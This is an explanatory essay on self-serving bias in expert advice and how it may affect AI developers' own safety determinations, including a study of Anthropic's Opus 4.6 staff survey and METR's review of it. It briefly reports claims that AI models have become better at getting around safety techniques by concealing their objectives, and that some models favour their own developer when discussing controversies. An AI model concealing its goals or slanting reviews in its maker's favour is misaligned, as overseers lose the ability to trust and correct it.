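In the first version, an adviser could tell herself that a cautious client would prefer A, because A paid at least $2 and B might pay only $1. That excuse was much weaker in the second version, where B's worst outcome was as good as A's worst and its best was $2 better than A's best, so B's only drawback was that its payments varied more. Learning of the commission first still raised recommendations of A by 28 percentage points, about as much as before. The gap disappeared only in the third version, where B's worst outcome was better than A's best.

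If every client had followed the advice, the average client would have lost about 28 cents more in each of the first two versions when the adviser learned of the commission first. Making the right answer obvious in the third version removed the effect of timing, but about 30% of advisers still recommended A. Each of those recommendations would have cost the client $3, so the average client would have lost about 90 cents, the most in any version.

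### Why the timing gap suggests self-deception

All the advisers with a commission had seen the same investments and knew about the commission by the time they made their recommendation. An adviser willing to mislead the client knowingly could do so whether she learned of the commission before or after seeing the investments, so deliberate bias should produce no gap between the two groups' recommendations. Self-serving bias should produce one, because only the advisers who knew about the commission early could let it affect how they weighed the risks and benefits.

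*Self-Deception Can Guide Financial Advice* (Kish, 2020) includes a control group of advisers who had nothing to gain from their recommendations. It reports that the commission no longer influenced advisers who learned of it after evaluating the investments. This suggests most were unwilling to go against a judgment they had already formed, at least for a $1 commission.

The experiment also avoids a problem with the 1995 motorcycle case, in which students who learned their side late had already written down a neutral estimate. These advisers did not write down or announce their evaluations, so they had no recorded figure to contradict, though they may still have felt uncomfortable contradicting themselves privately.

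At the end of each experiment, the advisers picked an investment for themselves. Kish reports that they continued to choose A even though it was the worse investment. Advisers who were deliberately lying would presumably have recommended A but chosen B. Like the Canadian advisers who bought expensive funds with their own savings, these advisers seem to have believed their own advice. However, they chose for themselves after advising the client, so some may have picked A to stay consistent with their advice.

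Attention could also explain part of the gap. An adviser who has just read that A pays a commission may look at A more closely and notice more of its good points, even without wanting to reach a particular conclusion. An experiment that mentioned A first, but with no commission, would help separate the two explanations.

The third version is puzzling. The advisers who recommended A there had no plausible excuse, so most were probably careless or knowingly biased. If about as many advisers in the first version were willing to mislead clients knowingly, the commission should have visibly affected those who learned of it late.

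### When it pays to mislead oneself

Gneezy and colleagues explain their results with a simplified version of the model in Bénabou's *The Economics of Motivated Beliefs* (2015). Bénabou separates the demand for distorted beliefs from their supply. People may want a false belief because it makes them feel better or helps them perform better. They can get it by avoiding evidence, by explaining away evidence they have already seen, or by doing things that they then treat as proof. An adviser who has to look at the evidence before advising can't avoid it, so she has to explain it away.

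Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility*, built a related model that includes the order in which information arrives. They treat the adviser as two selves, an earlier one who sees the evidence and a later one who makes the recommendation. The two may differ in how much they mind harming the client, just as someone may plan in the morning to be honest and give in to temptation by the afternoon.

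Let *c* be the commission in dollars. The earlier self feels as bad about harming the client as about losing *m*₀ dollars, and the later self feels as bad about it as about losing *m*₁ dollars. Both *m*₀ and *m*₁ are drawn independently and uniformly from zero to *K*. *K* is larger than *c*, so the later self will sometimes refuse the commission.

Suppose the earlier self sees evidence that the product with the commission is worse for the client. If she passes it on, the later self recommends the product only when *m*₁ is no more than *c*, which happens with probability *c*/*K*. If she suppresses it, and the later self always recommends the product when she has no evidence, the commission is certain. From the earlier self's point of view, suppressing the evidence therefore gains

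(*c* − *m*₀)(1 − *c*/*K*).

This is positive whenever *m*₀ is less than *c*, so self-deception benefits an adviser who would accept the commission at the client's expense now but fears that she might feel too guilty to do so later. If the commission is 15 cents, the maximum moral cost is 25 cents and her earlier self puts the moral cost at only 5 cents, self-deception gains her 10 cents × 0.4, or 4 cents.

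But she can't suppress the evidence every time. The later self knows that she sometimes forgets unwelcome evidence, so having none makes her suspicious. Let *φ* be the chance that the evidence goes against the commission, *λ* the chance that the earlier self takes the evidence in at all, and *s* the share of unwelcome evidence that she suppresses. When the later self has no evidence, the chance that it was unwelcome is

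*r* = *φ*(1 − *λ* + *λs*) / (1 − *λ* + *λφs*).

She then recommends the product if *r* × *m*₁ is no more than *c*. For this to hold even when her moral cost is at its maximum, *r* can't exceed *c*/*K*. Solving for *s* gives the most that the earlier self can suppress without making the later self hesitate:

*s* = (1 − *λ*)(*c* − *φK*) / (*λφ*(*K* − *c*)), up to a limit of 1.

The model assumes that *c* is greater than *φK*, so that an adviser with no reason for suspicion takes the commission.

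Saccardo and Serra-Garcia assume that people pay more attention to what they see first, so *λ* is higher when the evidence comes before the commission. Suppose that *φ* is one half and that the adviser takes in the evidence 80% of the time when she sees it first, but only 50% when she sees the commission first. With the same invented amounts as before, she can suppress 12.5% of the unwelcome evidence in the first case and 50% in the second. When the evidence is unwelcome, she recommends the worse product 72% of the time if she saw the evidence first and 90% if she saw the commission first.

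Some of that difference would exist even without self-deception, because an inattentive adviser also misses evidence by accident. The model also predicts that, among advisers who understand how the order affects them, those with a low *m*₀ will want to see the commission first, and those with a high *m*₀ will want to see the evidence first so that they can judge it before the commission biases them.

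### Choosing when to see the commission

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia tested these predictions in online experiments in which 9,323 people acted as advisers. Product A paid the client $2 with a 60% chance and otherwise nothing. Product B paid $2 with an 80% chance if its quality was high and a 40% chance if it was low, and the two qualities were equally likely. Before advising, each adviser saw one random draw from B, either $2 or nothing. She also learned which product would earn her a 15-cent commission.

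Before the draw, both products were worth $1.20 to the client on average. A draw of $0 raised the chance that B was low quality to 75% and lowered its expected value to $1.00. An adviser with a commission on B could then earn 15 cents by recommending it, which cost the client 20 cents on average. If the draw was $2 and her commission was on A, recommending A cost the client about 13 cents.

When the researchers set the order, 79% of advisers with a conflict of interest who saw the commission first recommended the product that paid it, compared with 62% of those who saw the draw first. Without a conflict, the order made no significant difference. In another test, advisers who saw the commission and the draw on the same screen behaved much like those who saw the commission first. To protect their judgment, advisers apparently need time with the evidence before they learn what they stand to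 gain.

In the main experiment, advisers chose whether to see the draw or the commission first. When the choice was free, 45% of the general participants and 55% of 712 people who said they worked in finance, insurance or law asked to see the draw first. Many of them could have been indifferent, so the researchers also charged some general participants 5 cents, a third of the commission, for one order or the other. Thirty per cent paid to see the draw first, and 41% paid to see the commission first.

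The advisers who chose to see the draw first seem to have wanted to protect their judgment. When asked why, 41% of the general participants and 53% of the professionals who made this choice said they wanted to limit bias, compared with 5% and 7% of those who chose to see the commission first. In a separate task, advisers could put off learning their commission until after they had made a recommendation. About 55% of those who had preferred to see the draw first chose to wait, compared with about 31% of the others.

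In another experiment, the researchers varied the commission but kept the price of seeing it first at 5 cents. When the commission was 1 cent, 13% of advisers paid even though they could not recover the cost, which gives a rough idea of how many people may have paid out of curiosity or carelessness. The share rose to 41% for a commission of 15 cents but only to 44% for one of 30 cents. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia suggest that a large enough commission reduces the moral conflict, so advisers need less help persuading themselves.

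### How much the order changed the advice

People who ask to see their commission first may give worse advice because seeing it first affects their judgment or because they are more selfish. To separate these explanations, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia randomly gave advisers their preferred order 75% of the time and the opposite order otherwise. When advisers got their preferred order, those who chose to see the commission first were about 20 percentage points more likely than the others to recommend the product that paid them. This difference disappeared when advisers got the opposite order.

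The order therefore seems to explain about half of the gap. Advisers who wanted to see the commission first recommended the product that paid them about 10 points less often if they had to see the draw first. Those who wanted to see the draw first recommended it about 9 points more often if they had to see the commission first. The rest reflects differences between the advisers. An adviser who wanted to protect her judgment but had to see the commission first gave advice about as biased as that of a more selfish adviser who had to see the draw first.

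These results also bear on a philosophical puzzle about self-deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *self deception* explains that a strategy one knows to be deceitful seems bound to fail, so it is hard to see how anyone could deceive herself on purpose. Yet advisers who asked to see their commission first gave more biased advice when they saw it first than when they did not. A purely deliberate liar should have given the same advice in either order, so willingness to mislead the client does not fully explain the difference, although about 36% of those who asked to see the commission first said they were interested in it.

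The advisers' stated beliefs are weaker evidence of self-deception than their advice. After making a recommendation, they estimated how likely it was that B was low quality. On average, their estimates moved too little from the initial 50%, and less when the evidence went against their commission. A rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that, after a draw of nothing that went against their commission, advisers who had chosen to see the commission first, and did, put the chance at about 61%. Those who had chosen to see the draw first, and did, put it at about 63%. The correct answer was 75%. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = .079).

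The two groups' beliefs differed by only two percentage points, far less than their advice did. B is worse than A when the chance of low quality exceeds 50%, and both groups' average estimates were above that, so on average both still believed that B was worse for the client. A minority may have fully persuaded themselves otherwise. Advisers may also have changed a belief that nobody measured, such as whether it was wrong to recommend a slightly worse product. But many of them probably knew they were giving poor advice, so the experiment seems to show a mixture of deliberate and self-serving bias.

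Other people can partly foresee the effect of the order. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia asked 498 people to choose the order for someone else. These people never saw the commission or the draw, so curiosity could not explain their choices. When they were paid if the adviser recommended the product with the commission, 58% showed her the commission first, compared with 44% when they were paid if she recommended the best product for the client. A sales manager who understands the effect could get biased advice from honest staff, for example by announcing commissions before training them on the products.

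### Bias that outlasts the bonus

Zhuoqiong Chen and Tobias Gesche found that the bias an incentive creates can persist after the incentive ends. In an experiment reported in an earlier version of *Persistent bias in advice-giving*, advisers recommended one of three investments to a less informed client. Only someone who enjoyed risk should have wanted the riskiest one. Half of the advisers recommended it when they could earn a bonus for doing so, compared with 4% in a control group without the bonus.

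The researchers then removed the bonus and asked for a second recommendation on the same investments. Advisers who had previously had the bonus were still almost six times as likely as the control group to recommend the riskiest one. If the control group stayed at about 4%, roughly a quarter of the advisers who had lost the bonus still recommended it. The later version of Chen and Gesche's *Persistent bias in advice-giving* reports that advisers also chose the risky option for themselves more often.

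These advisers may have come to believe that the risky investment was good. *Persistent bias in advice-giving* offers a different explanation, that advisers want to appear incorruptible. An adviser who recommends the risky investment when a bonus is offered and a safer one when it isn't has more or less admitted that the bonus swayed her. By repeating her advice, and even following it herself, she can appear to have meant it. She could do this without changing her beliefs, although it may be easier if she believes the advice.

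The adviser's second recommendation concerned the same options as her first, so the result doesn't show that a bonus leaves an adviser with a general preference for risky investments. It fits the observation that credit analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers but apparently not those of other companies. An expert may stay committed to one verdict after she no longer has a stake in it and still judge the next case fairly.

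In *Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice*, Chen and Gesche (2016) apply their finding to Britain's Retail Distribution Review, which banned commission-based financial advice. An adviser who spent years recommending a fund for its commission might keep recommending it after the ban. The experiment supports this concern for products an adviser has already recommended. It is weaker evidence about new products, or about new advisers who never earned a commission.

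### Small stakes and experts who already know

Most advisers in the 2023 experiments could earn a commission of only 15 cents, in a study that took five to seven minutes. Kish notes that the participants in *Bribing the Self* had no financial background. The professionals in the later work reported their industry, which the researchers could not verify, and they advised on coloured balls rather than on products they knew.

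Saccardo and Serra-Garcia also raised all the payments, tenfold in one test with 275 people and a hundredfold in another with 110, and found no significant change in the effect of the order. This is reassuring but not very strong evidence, because with so few people the researchers could have missed a fairly large change.

Evidence from medicine suggests that high stakes don't necessarily make people face unwelcome facts. Bénabou describes a study of 700 people who each had a parent with the gene for Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, and so had a 50% chance of inheriting it. As their symptoms worsened, clinicians' estimates of their chance of having the disease rose as high as 99%, but the patients' own estimates stayed near 40% on average. Fewer than 5% took the genetic test. Those who didn't made much the same decisions about work, marriage and money as people with no risk.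 Because they were protecting themselves from dread rather than earning money, the study shows only that people can resist strong evidence when a great deal depends on it.

Expertise may not help either, because experts can also use their skill to find better arguments for a convenient conclusion. Bénabou cites research in which people with better analytical skills were sometimes more prone to distorted conclusions on subjects tied to their values, such as gun control, but not on neutral subjects.

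The most serious difference between these experiments and professional life is that experts nearly always know their incentives before they look at the evidence. An auditor knows who hired her before she opens the accounts, and a surgeon knows how her hospital pays her before she meets the patient. Few can choose to find out later. The experiments may therefore describe how a new commission affects a fresh judgment better than how an expert judges after twenty years under the same incentive.

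Organisations can sometimes arrange for experts to assess the evidence before they learn of the incentive. A court could send a case file to a forensic expert without revealing which side wants the report, and an accounting firm could ask a colleague who doesn't know the client's name to value an asset. When the incentive can't be hidden, experts can set their criteria before they see the results, as some AI developers do when they decide in advance which test results would call for stronger safeguards. This is a weaker protection than the one in the experiments, because an expert who knows what she stands to gain may choose criteria that favour her.

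Voluntary blinding would also miss many of the advisers who need it most, since the more selfish ones preferred to see their commission first. Organisations may not adopt blinding even where people favour it. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia cite research in which 91% of participants in a mock hiring task chose not to see potentially biasing information about the candidates, yet few real employers have policies to hide it.

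## What this evidence predicts about AI developers judging their own systems

An AI company can't easily hide the incentive from the people who judge a new model, because most insiders who understand the model also have a stake in its success. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. They then make a safety determination, a formal judgment that the model is safe enough to release or that it falls below a capability threshold. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards.

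The experiments on auditors, physicians and advisers did not include AI developers, so their results can suggest what kinds of bias to look for, but not how much to expect.

### What developers' staff stand to gain

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at $83 each. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the company's employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion units of other equity. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts the employees' combined holdings at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million for each of 5,300 people. The typical employee has less than this average because early staff hold so much. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million. *Anthropic's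 IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) reports that at least 400 early hires would have $100 million or more, and that the seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

Equity is contingent pay, because its value depends partly on what the company releases and when. If a delay cut Anthropic's share price by 5%, an employee with $10 million in shares would lose $500,000 on paper, and each co-founder, with more than $20 billion, would lose over $1 billion. Under the company's policy, as described in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), co-founder and chief executive Dario Amodei makes the final decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

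Anthropic has tried to give some power to people without a financial stake. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust whose "financially disinterested" trustees can elect most of the board. But NPR reports that the co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them.

The company also needs new models to keep its customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the previous quarter. He considers that weak growth for Anthropic and attributes it partly to a period when its models compared less well with rivals'. Sharma suggests that boards estimate the cost of a 90-day delay before approving a launch. If Anthropic lost one quarter of growth at that rate to such a delay, its revenue for the next quarter would be about $7.6 billion lower.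 Mowshowitz also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which it must pay whether or not a model is late.

OpenAI has postponed its own public offering, but its staff can also have a lot to lose. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in 2024, risked about $2 million in equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, according to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026).

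Career incentives may matter as much as equity. In the comments on Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), one Anthropic employee said that equity had a tiny influence compared with other pressures, such as a stable, high-status job and the opinions of colleagues. Carlsmith added that someone with no equity might still avoid conflict at work to protect a cash salary. In Hong and Kubik's study, optimistic stock analysts were more likely to move to better jobs, and a safety evaluator who keeps delaying launches might also find it harder to get promoted.

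### How a safety determination differs from an audit

| | Audit | Prescription | Investment advice | Safety determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Detailed rules, but estimates need judgment | Guidelines, but patients differ | Costs are clear, future returns are not | The developer writes the thresholds and interprets the tests |
| Feedback | A failure may emerge years later | Patients often return, but the cause of a change is unclear | Regular but noisy returns | Quick for minor misuse, perhaps too late for a catastrophe |
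| Victims | Investors, mostly strangers | A patient the physician meets | A client the adviser knows | Potentially anyone |
| Liability | Lawsuits and regulators | Malpractice claims | Depends on the adviser's legal duties | Still developing, and limited by what the company can pay |
| Professional norms | Licences and independence rules | A long tradition of putting patients first | A duty to clients for some advisers | No common licence, but many staff care strongly about safety |

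Safety determinations leave a lot of room for interpretation. A model that completes a dangerous task clearly has the ability, but when a model fails, the testers may not have found the right way to draw the ability out. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure how well they are aligned might decline.

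Even an evaluator who recognises a danger has to judge whether stopping would help. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, said in an interview quoted under Carlsmith's post that in unclear cases his decision would depend mainly on what a pause could accomplish. It might persuade governments and other companies to act, or they might laugh and carry on. Nobody can check in advance how they would respond, and it would suit the company to predict that its rivals would carry on.

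Feedback is also poor. An auditor may eventually learn that a client she approved has collapsed, but a developer that releases ten models without a catastrophe can't tell whether the models were safe or it was lucky. The threat of lawsuits is a limited deterrent to large harms because a company can't pay out more than it has. Once the damage is enough to bankrupt it, further damage costs it nothing. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

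The effect of professional norms is harder to assess. AI evaluators have no equivalent of the accounting profession's independence rules, but many chose the work because they fear what AI could do. In Sah's experiments, disclosing a conflict of interest typically reduced bias among real advisers whose norms put clients first, so a strong sense of duty may help. Justice Scalia's defence of his duck-hunting trip suggests that such a sense of duty can also stop people from looking for a bias they don't feel.

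### Predictions, from the strongest to the weakest

The evidence best supports the prediction that a developer's staff will interpret ambiguous test results more leniently than equally qualified people with no stake. Experiments on auditors and forensic experts found this kind of shift, and it was smaller among the forensic experts when scoring left less room for judgment. The gap between AI staff and outsiders should therefore be widest where evaluators must weigh mixed evidence and narrowest where a test has a fixed pass mark. Because nobody in those experiments had $10 million at stake, they are strong evidence of the effect's direction but weak evidence of its size.

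The evidence moderately supports the prediction that staff will examine alarming results harder than reassuring ones. An evaluator who sees a model do something dangerous may rerun the test, look for a bug and ask whether the task was realistic. If the model fails to do it, she may just record the failure. Kunda's account and Dawson's logic puzzle suggest this pattern, but most of the evidence comes from people who weren't making professional judgments. Staff may also check alarming results more because they are more surprising, so a fair comparison would count the checks made on alarming and reassuring results that staff had considered equally unlikely.

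The evidence also moderately supports the prediction that most biased evaluators will be sincere. The agents who valued E-Settle bet on their own slanted figures, and Canadian financial advisers bought expensive funds with their own savings. But Gujarat's pollution auditors and the coin-jar advisers mostly knew their figures were wrong, so some deliberate bias is likely, especially where the facts are clear.

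On the day of the share sale, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. That promise would restrain a company tempted to release a model it believed to be dangerous, but it offers less protection against self-serving bias, which makes people confident too soon. The Anthropic employee who discounted the effect of equity said they rarely thought about it when arguing for commercially costly measures. Another commenter replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders could reasonably doubt this self-assessment, and introspection can't determine whether equity influenced the employee's judgment.

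Disclosure alone will probably do little to protect the public. Anyone can read in Anthropic's filing that its staff own shares, but they can't work out from this how much to discount a particular safety determination. The evidence for this prediction is moderate. The evidence that disclosure would make developers' judgments worse is weak, because experiments on that effect gave mixed results.

*Nothing to Declare* found that disclosure helped when advisers could decline the conflict of interest, which gives some support for letting evaluators avoid theirs. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* points out that nearly everyone whose job is to raise the alarm stands to lose a lot of money by doing so, and proposes that companies pay these people in cash rather than equity. This would remove a large financial stake but perhaps not most of the bias, since even the E-Settle agents on a fixed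 fee favoured their own side. Evaluators paid in cash would still work for the developer, alongside colleagues who want to release the model.

The weakest prediction is that a company will judge its models less carefully because it sees itself as safety-minded. This effect, called moral licensing, has mostly failed to replicate and may appear only when people know that others are watching, as a company does when it makes public promises. Public promises could also encourage a company to act consistently with them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training a new model to strengthen its protection against theft. The bias blind spot is a better-supported reason to expect safety-minded people to trust their own judgment too much.

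### An illustration with five reviewers

A small bias in each reviewer can matter a lot to a panel. The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any company.

The two approval rates in the audit experiment, 29% and 21%, give an odds ratio of about 1.54. Suppose an unbiased reviewer would wrongly clear a dangerous model 20% of the time, which is odds of 0.25. For a reviewer with the same bias as in the experiment, the odds would be 1.54 times higher, about 0.385, which is a 28% chance of wrongly clearing the model.

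Now suppose that five reviewers vote and the majority decides. If each has a chance *p* of being wrong, and their errors are otherwise independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

| Chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model | Unbiased | Biased |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly clear case, one reviewer | 20% | 28% |
| Fairly clear case, majority of five | 6% | 14% |
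| Very ambiguous case, one reviewer | 45% | 56% |
| Very ambiguous case, majority of five | 41% | 61% |

In the fairly clear case, the panel makes fewer mistakes than one reviewer because the reviewers' separate errors partly cancel out. Their shared bias does not cancel out, so it more than doubles the panel's error rate. A panel would need eleven biased reviewers to do as well as five unbiased ones. In the very ambiguous case, the bias makes each reviewer more likely to be wrong than right, so the panel does worse than a single reviewer.

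The odds ratio is only a rough guide, because the audit experiment had no neutral group and the auditors had nothing at stake. Real reviewers see the same test results and talk to each other, so their errors are correlated and a panel would help less than these figures suggest.

Adding AI reviewers might not solve the problem. Nolan reports that Anthropic's models already do a growing share of its research, including its safety research. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found strong evidence that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek tend to discuss their own company's controversies more favourably than other companies'. It found no such evidence for models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Discussing a controversy is different from grading a safety test, but if the favouritism extended to safety reviews, many copies of one model would probably share it.

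### Whether fear of a catastrophe cancels the stake

An AI catastrophe could kill the developer who approved the model, along with her family, whereas an auditor who approves false accounts harms other people. The developer might therefore have as strong a reason to be careful as anyone.

An invented example shows why this may not be enough. Suppose an employee with $10 million in shares expects a three-month delay to cost her $500,000, and releasing the model now adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. If she values her life at $10 million, her expected loss from the added risk, counting both her life and her shares, is only $2,000, so a selfish employee would favour release. But nearly all of the danger falls on the rest of the world's eight billion people, and the expected harm is 800,000 deaths.

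Few people who work on AI safety are that selfish, and most would presumably give up $500,000 to prevent 800,000 deaths. But someone has to estimate the risk first, and an employee who would never knowingly trade lives for money might still persuade herself that the chance is 1 in 100 million. The expected toll would then be 80 deaths, and release would seem much easier to defend.

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* argues that a company following its financial interests would accept some risk of human extinction in return for more revenue, because extinction is no worse for its finances than bankruptcy. It could do so even if nearly all its employees would prefer otherwise, for example by hiring people who already believe the risk is low. Linnainmaa and colleagues' evidence on financial advisers suggests that such selection can matter more than any change of mind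 on the job.

The co-founders' pledges to charity reduce what they personally stand to gain, but the charities would also lose if the share price fell. Carlsmith is keeping his equity for now partly because of the good he says he could do with the money, although he considers the conflict of interest real. Having a worthy use for the money may make it easier to justify keeping the stake.

### Whether incentives favour exaggerating the danger

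Many critics think AI companies are biased in the opposite direction. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that warnings of extinction make the companies' work seem supremely important and worth enormous investment. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) likewise thinks predictions of disaster attract press coverage and impress investors. Others suspect the companies of wanting rules that suit them. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) points out that large US developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models threaten their business.

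Alexander replies that people were warning about AI before they had a financial stake in it. In 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry, Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. Researchers without company ties are also worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Some people have given up money to warn about AI, including Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026.

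This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere. Amodei's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity, 10% to 25% according to Nolan, is also not far from other experts' estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Differences in knowledge may explain part of the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned.

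But Alexander's evidence concerns the danger of AI in general, whereas a safety determination concerns one model that the company wants to sell. Someone can sincerely believe AI might destroy humanity and still judge her own company's next model too leniently. Her fear can even help justify the release if she believes her company is more careful than the rivals who would otherwise take the lead. Some people who share the fear accuse Anthropic of recklessness. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed.

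If talk of extinction attracts investors, we would expect a company to emphasise it when selling shares. Anthropic's share prospectus is mixed evidence that this happens. Nolan thought its risk disclosures were perhaps the wildest that any company had made before going public, but Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had played the danger down and tried to sound like a normal company. Investors can also sue over risks that a prospectus leaves out, which gives companies a legal reason to list them, so the warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic's executives believe or want to sell.

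### Observations that would separate these views

The rival accounts make different predictions about how evaluators will judge their own company's models and those of competitors. To test these predictions, researchers could remove the names from test results of similar difficulty, then tell some evaluators that the model was their employer's and others that it was a competitor's. They could compare these judgments with those of outsiders who have no stake in the same results.

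| If this account is right | Staff rate their own company's model as | Staff rate a competitor's model as |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes make staff lenient | Safer than outsiders do | About as dangerous as outsiders do |
| Warnings are a sales pitch | More dangerous than outsiders do | About as dangerous as outsiders do |
| Warnings serve to restrict competitors | No more dangerous than outsiders do | More dangerous than outsiders do |
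| Fear of a catastrophe cancels the stake | About as dangerous as outsiders do | About as dangerous as outsiders do |
| Companies attract unusually worried people | More dangerous than outsiders do | More dangerous than outsiders do |

To separate sincere from deliberate bias, the researchers could also pay evaluators for accurate private predictions. An evaluator could bet on whether an outside team will get the model to complete a particular dangerous task within a month, since nobody can settle a bet on human extinction. If she publicly calls the model safe but bets that the team will succeed, her bias is deliberate. If evaluators bet in line with their public verdicts and lose more often than outsiders do, they are probably sincere but biased.

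Changes in people's holdings could provide evidence without an experiment. NPR reports that Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. If equity biases judgment, evaluators who sell most of their shares should become less lenient than similar colleagues who keep theirs. But people choose when to sell, and those who are already worried may sell first. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, moved his stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 and now says that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down (New York Times, quoted in Matrice Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). He was worried about AI before the transfer, so his case can't show whether giving up the money changed his judgment. A company could get better evidence by randomly choosing which evaluators to pay in cash, at the same total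 value, and comparing their private predictions with those of colleagues who still hold equity.

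## How AI developers' own safety judgments have been made, 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed a capability threshold called AI R&D-4. Under the company's policy, a model crossed this threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Such a model might speed up AI development until people could no longer assess the risks in time. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. The model's *System Card* (2026), in which Anthropic reports its tests, gives enough detail to compare that judgment with the predictions.

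### A survey of sixteen colleagues

Anthropic could no longer use tests with a fixed pass mark to settle whether Opus 4.6 could do a researcher's whole job, because the model had passed most of them. One test was to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic treated a 300-fold speedup as equal to 40 hours of expert work, and Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental set of tools. A model can pass such tests and still be unable to do the whole job, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

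The survey asked whether three months of better tools and supporting software could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

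Anthropic had a reason to question these people, because several had given other answers that didn't fit, such as that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. But it did not follow up with the eleven who gave reassuring answers. Estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, and a very high estimate would have been just as hard to reconcile with an answer of "unlikely".

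Questioning only the staff who answer yes can bias a survey even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose four of 16 staff think the model could do the job, and a quarter of each group misread the question and give the opposite answer. Three of the four say yes, and so do three of the other twelve. The company questions these six, finds three misunderstandings, and reports three yes answers. If it had questioned all 16, it would also have found the person who meant yes but answered no, and reported four.

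Anthropic had not decided in advance what result would count as crossing the threshold, although it expected that a model that crossed it would get many yes answers across most of the company. The survey for the previous model, Opus 4.5, had a rule, but it was lenient. Anthropic would rule the capability out if most staff thought the model couldn't automate a junior researcher's job and most thought it made them less than three times as productive. A quarter of the staff could have said the model could do the job without changing the verdict, although that many yes answers would be a strong reason to think it might be able to.

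### METR's verdict

Anthropic used the same survey in its February 2026 Risk Report, where it argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed that argument in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), drawing on the survey questions, which Anthropic had shared privately.

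The lowest answer staff could give to the main question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so if all 16 had put the chance at 40%, all 16 would have answered "unlikely". METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people give any percentage. Mowshowitz had made a similar objection in *Claude Opus 4.6* when the system card came out. He argued that a developer has to rule out a dangerous capability, and that even a 10% chance of having crossed the threshold should trigger the stronger safeguards.

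METR also thought the wording might have nudged people towards reassuring answers. The survey opened with a statement to staff that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and the main question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the wording and the small sample minor problems. It was more worried that people are poor judges of how AI affects their own work, as its earlier experiments with software developers had suggested.

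One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026) classed this as a significant issue in its original review. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording, and left the complaint out of its updated review.

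METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found the evidence in the Risk Report inadequate to show this. With only that evidence, it would probably have disagreed. It was persuaded by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that the model had automated a field of research. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but had no reason to think that the conversations put strong pressure on staff to change their answers.

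### Comparison with the predictions

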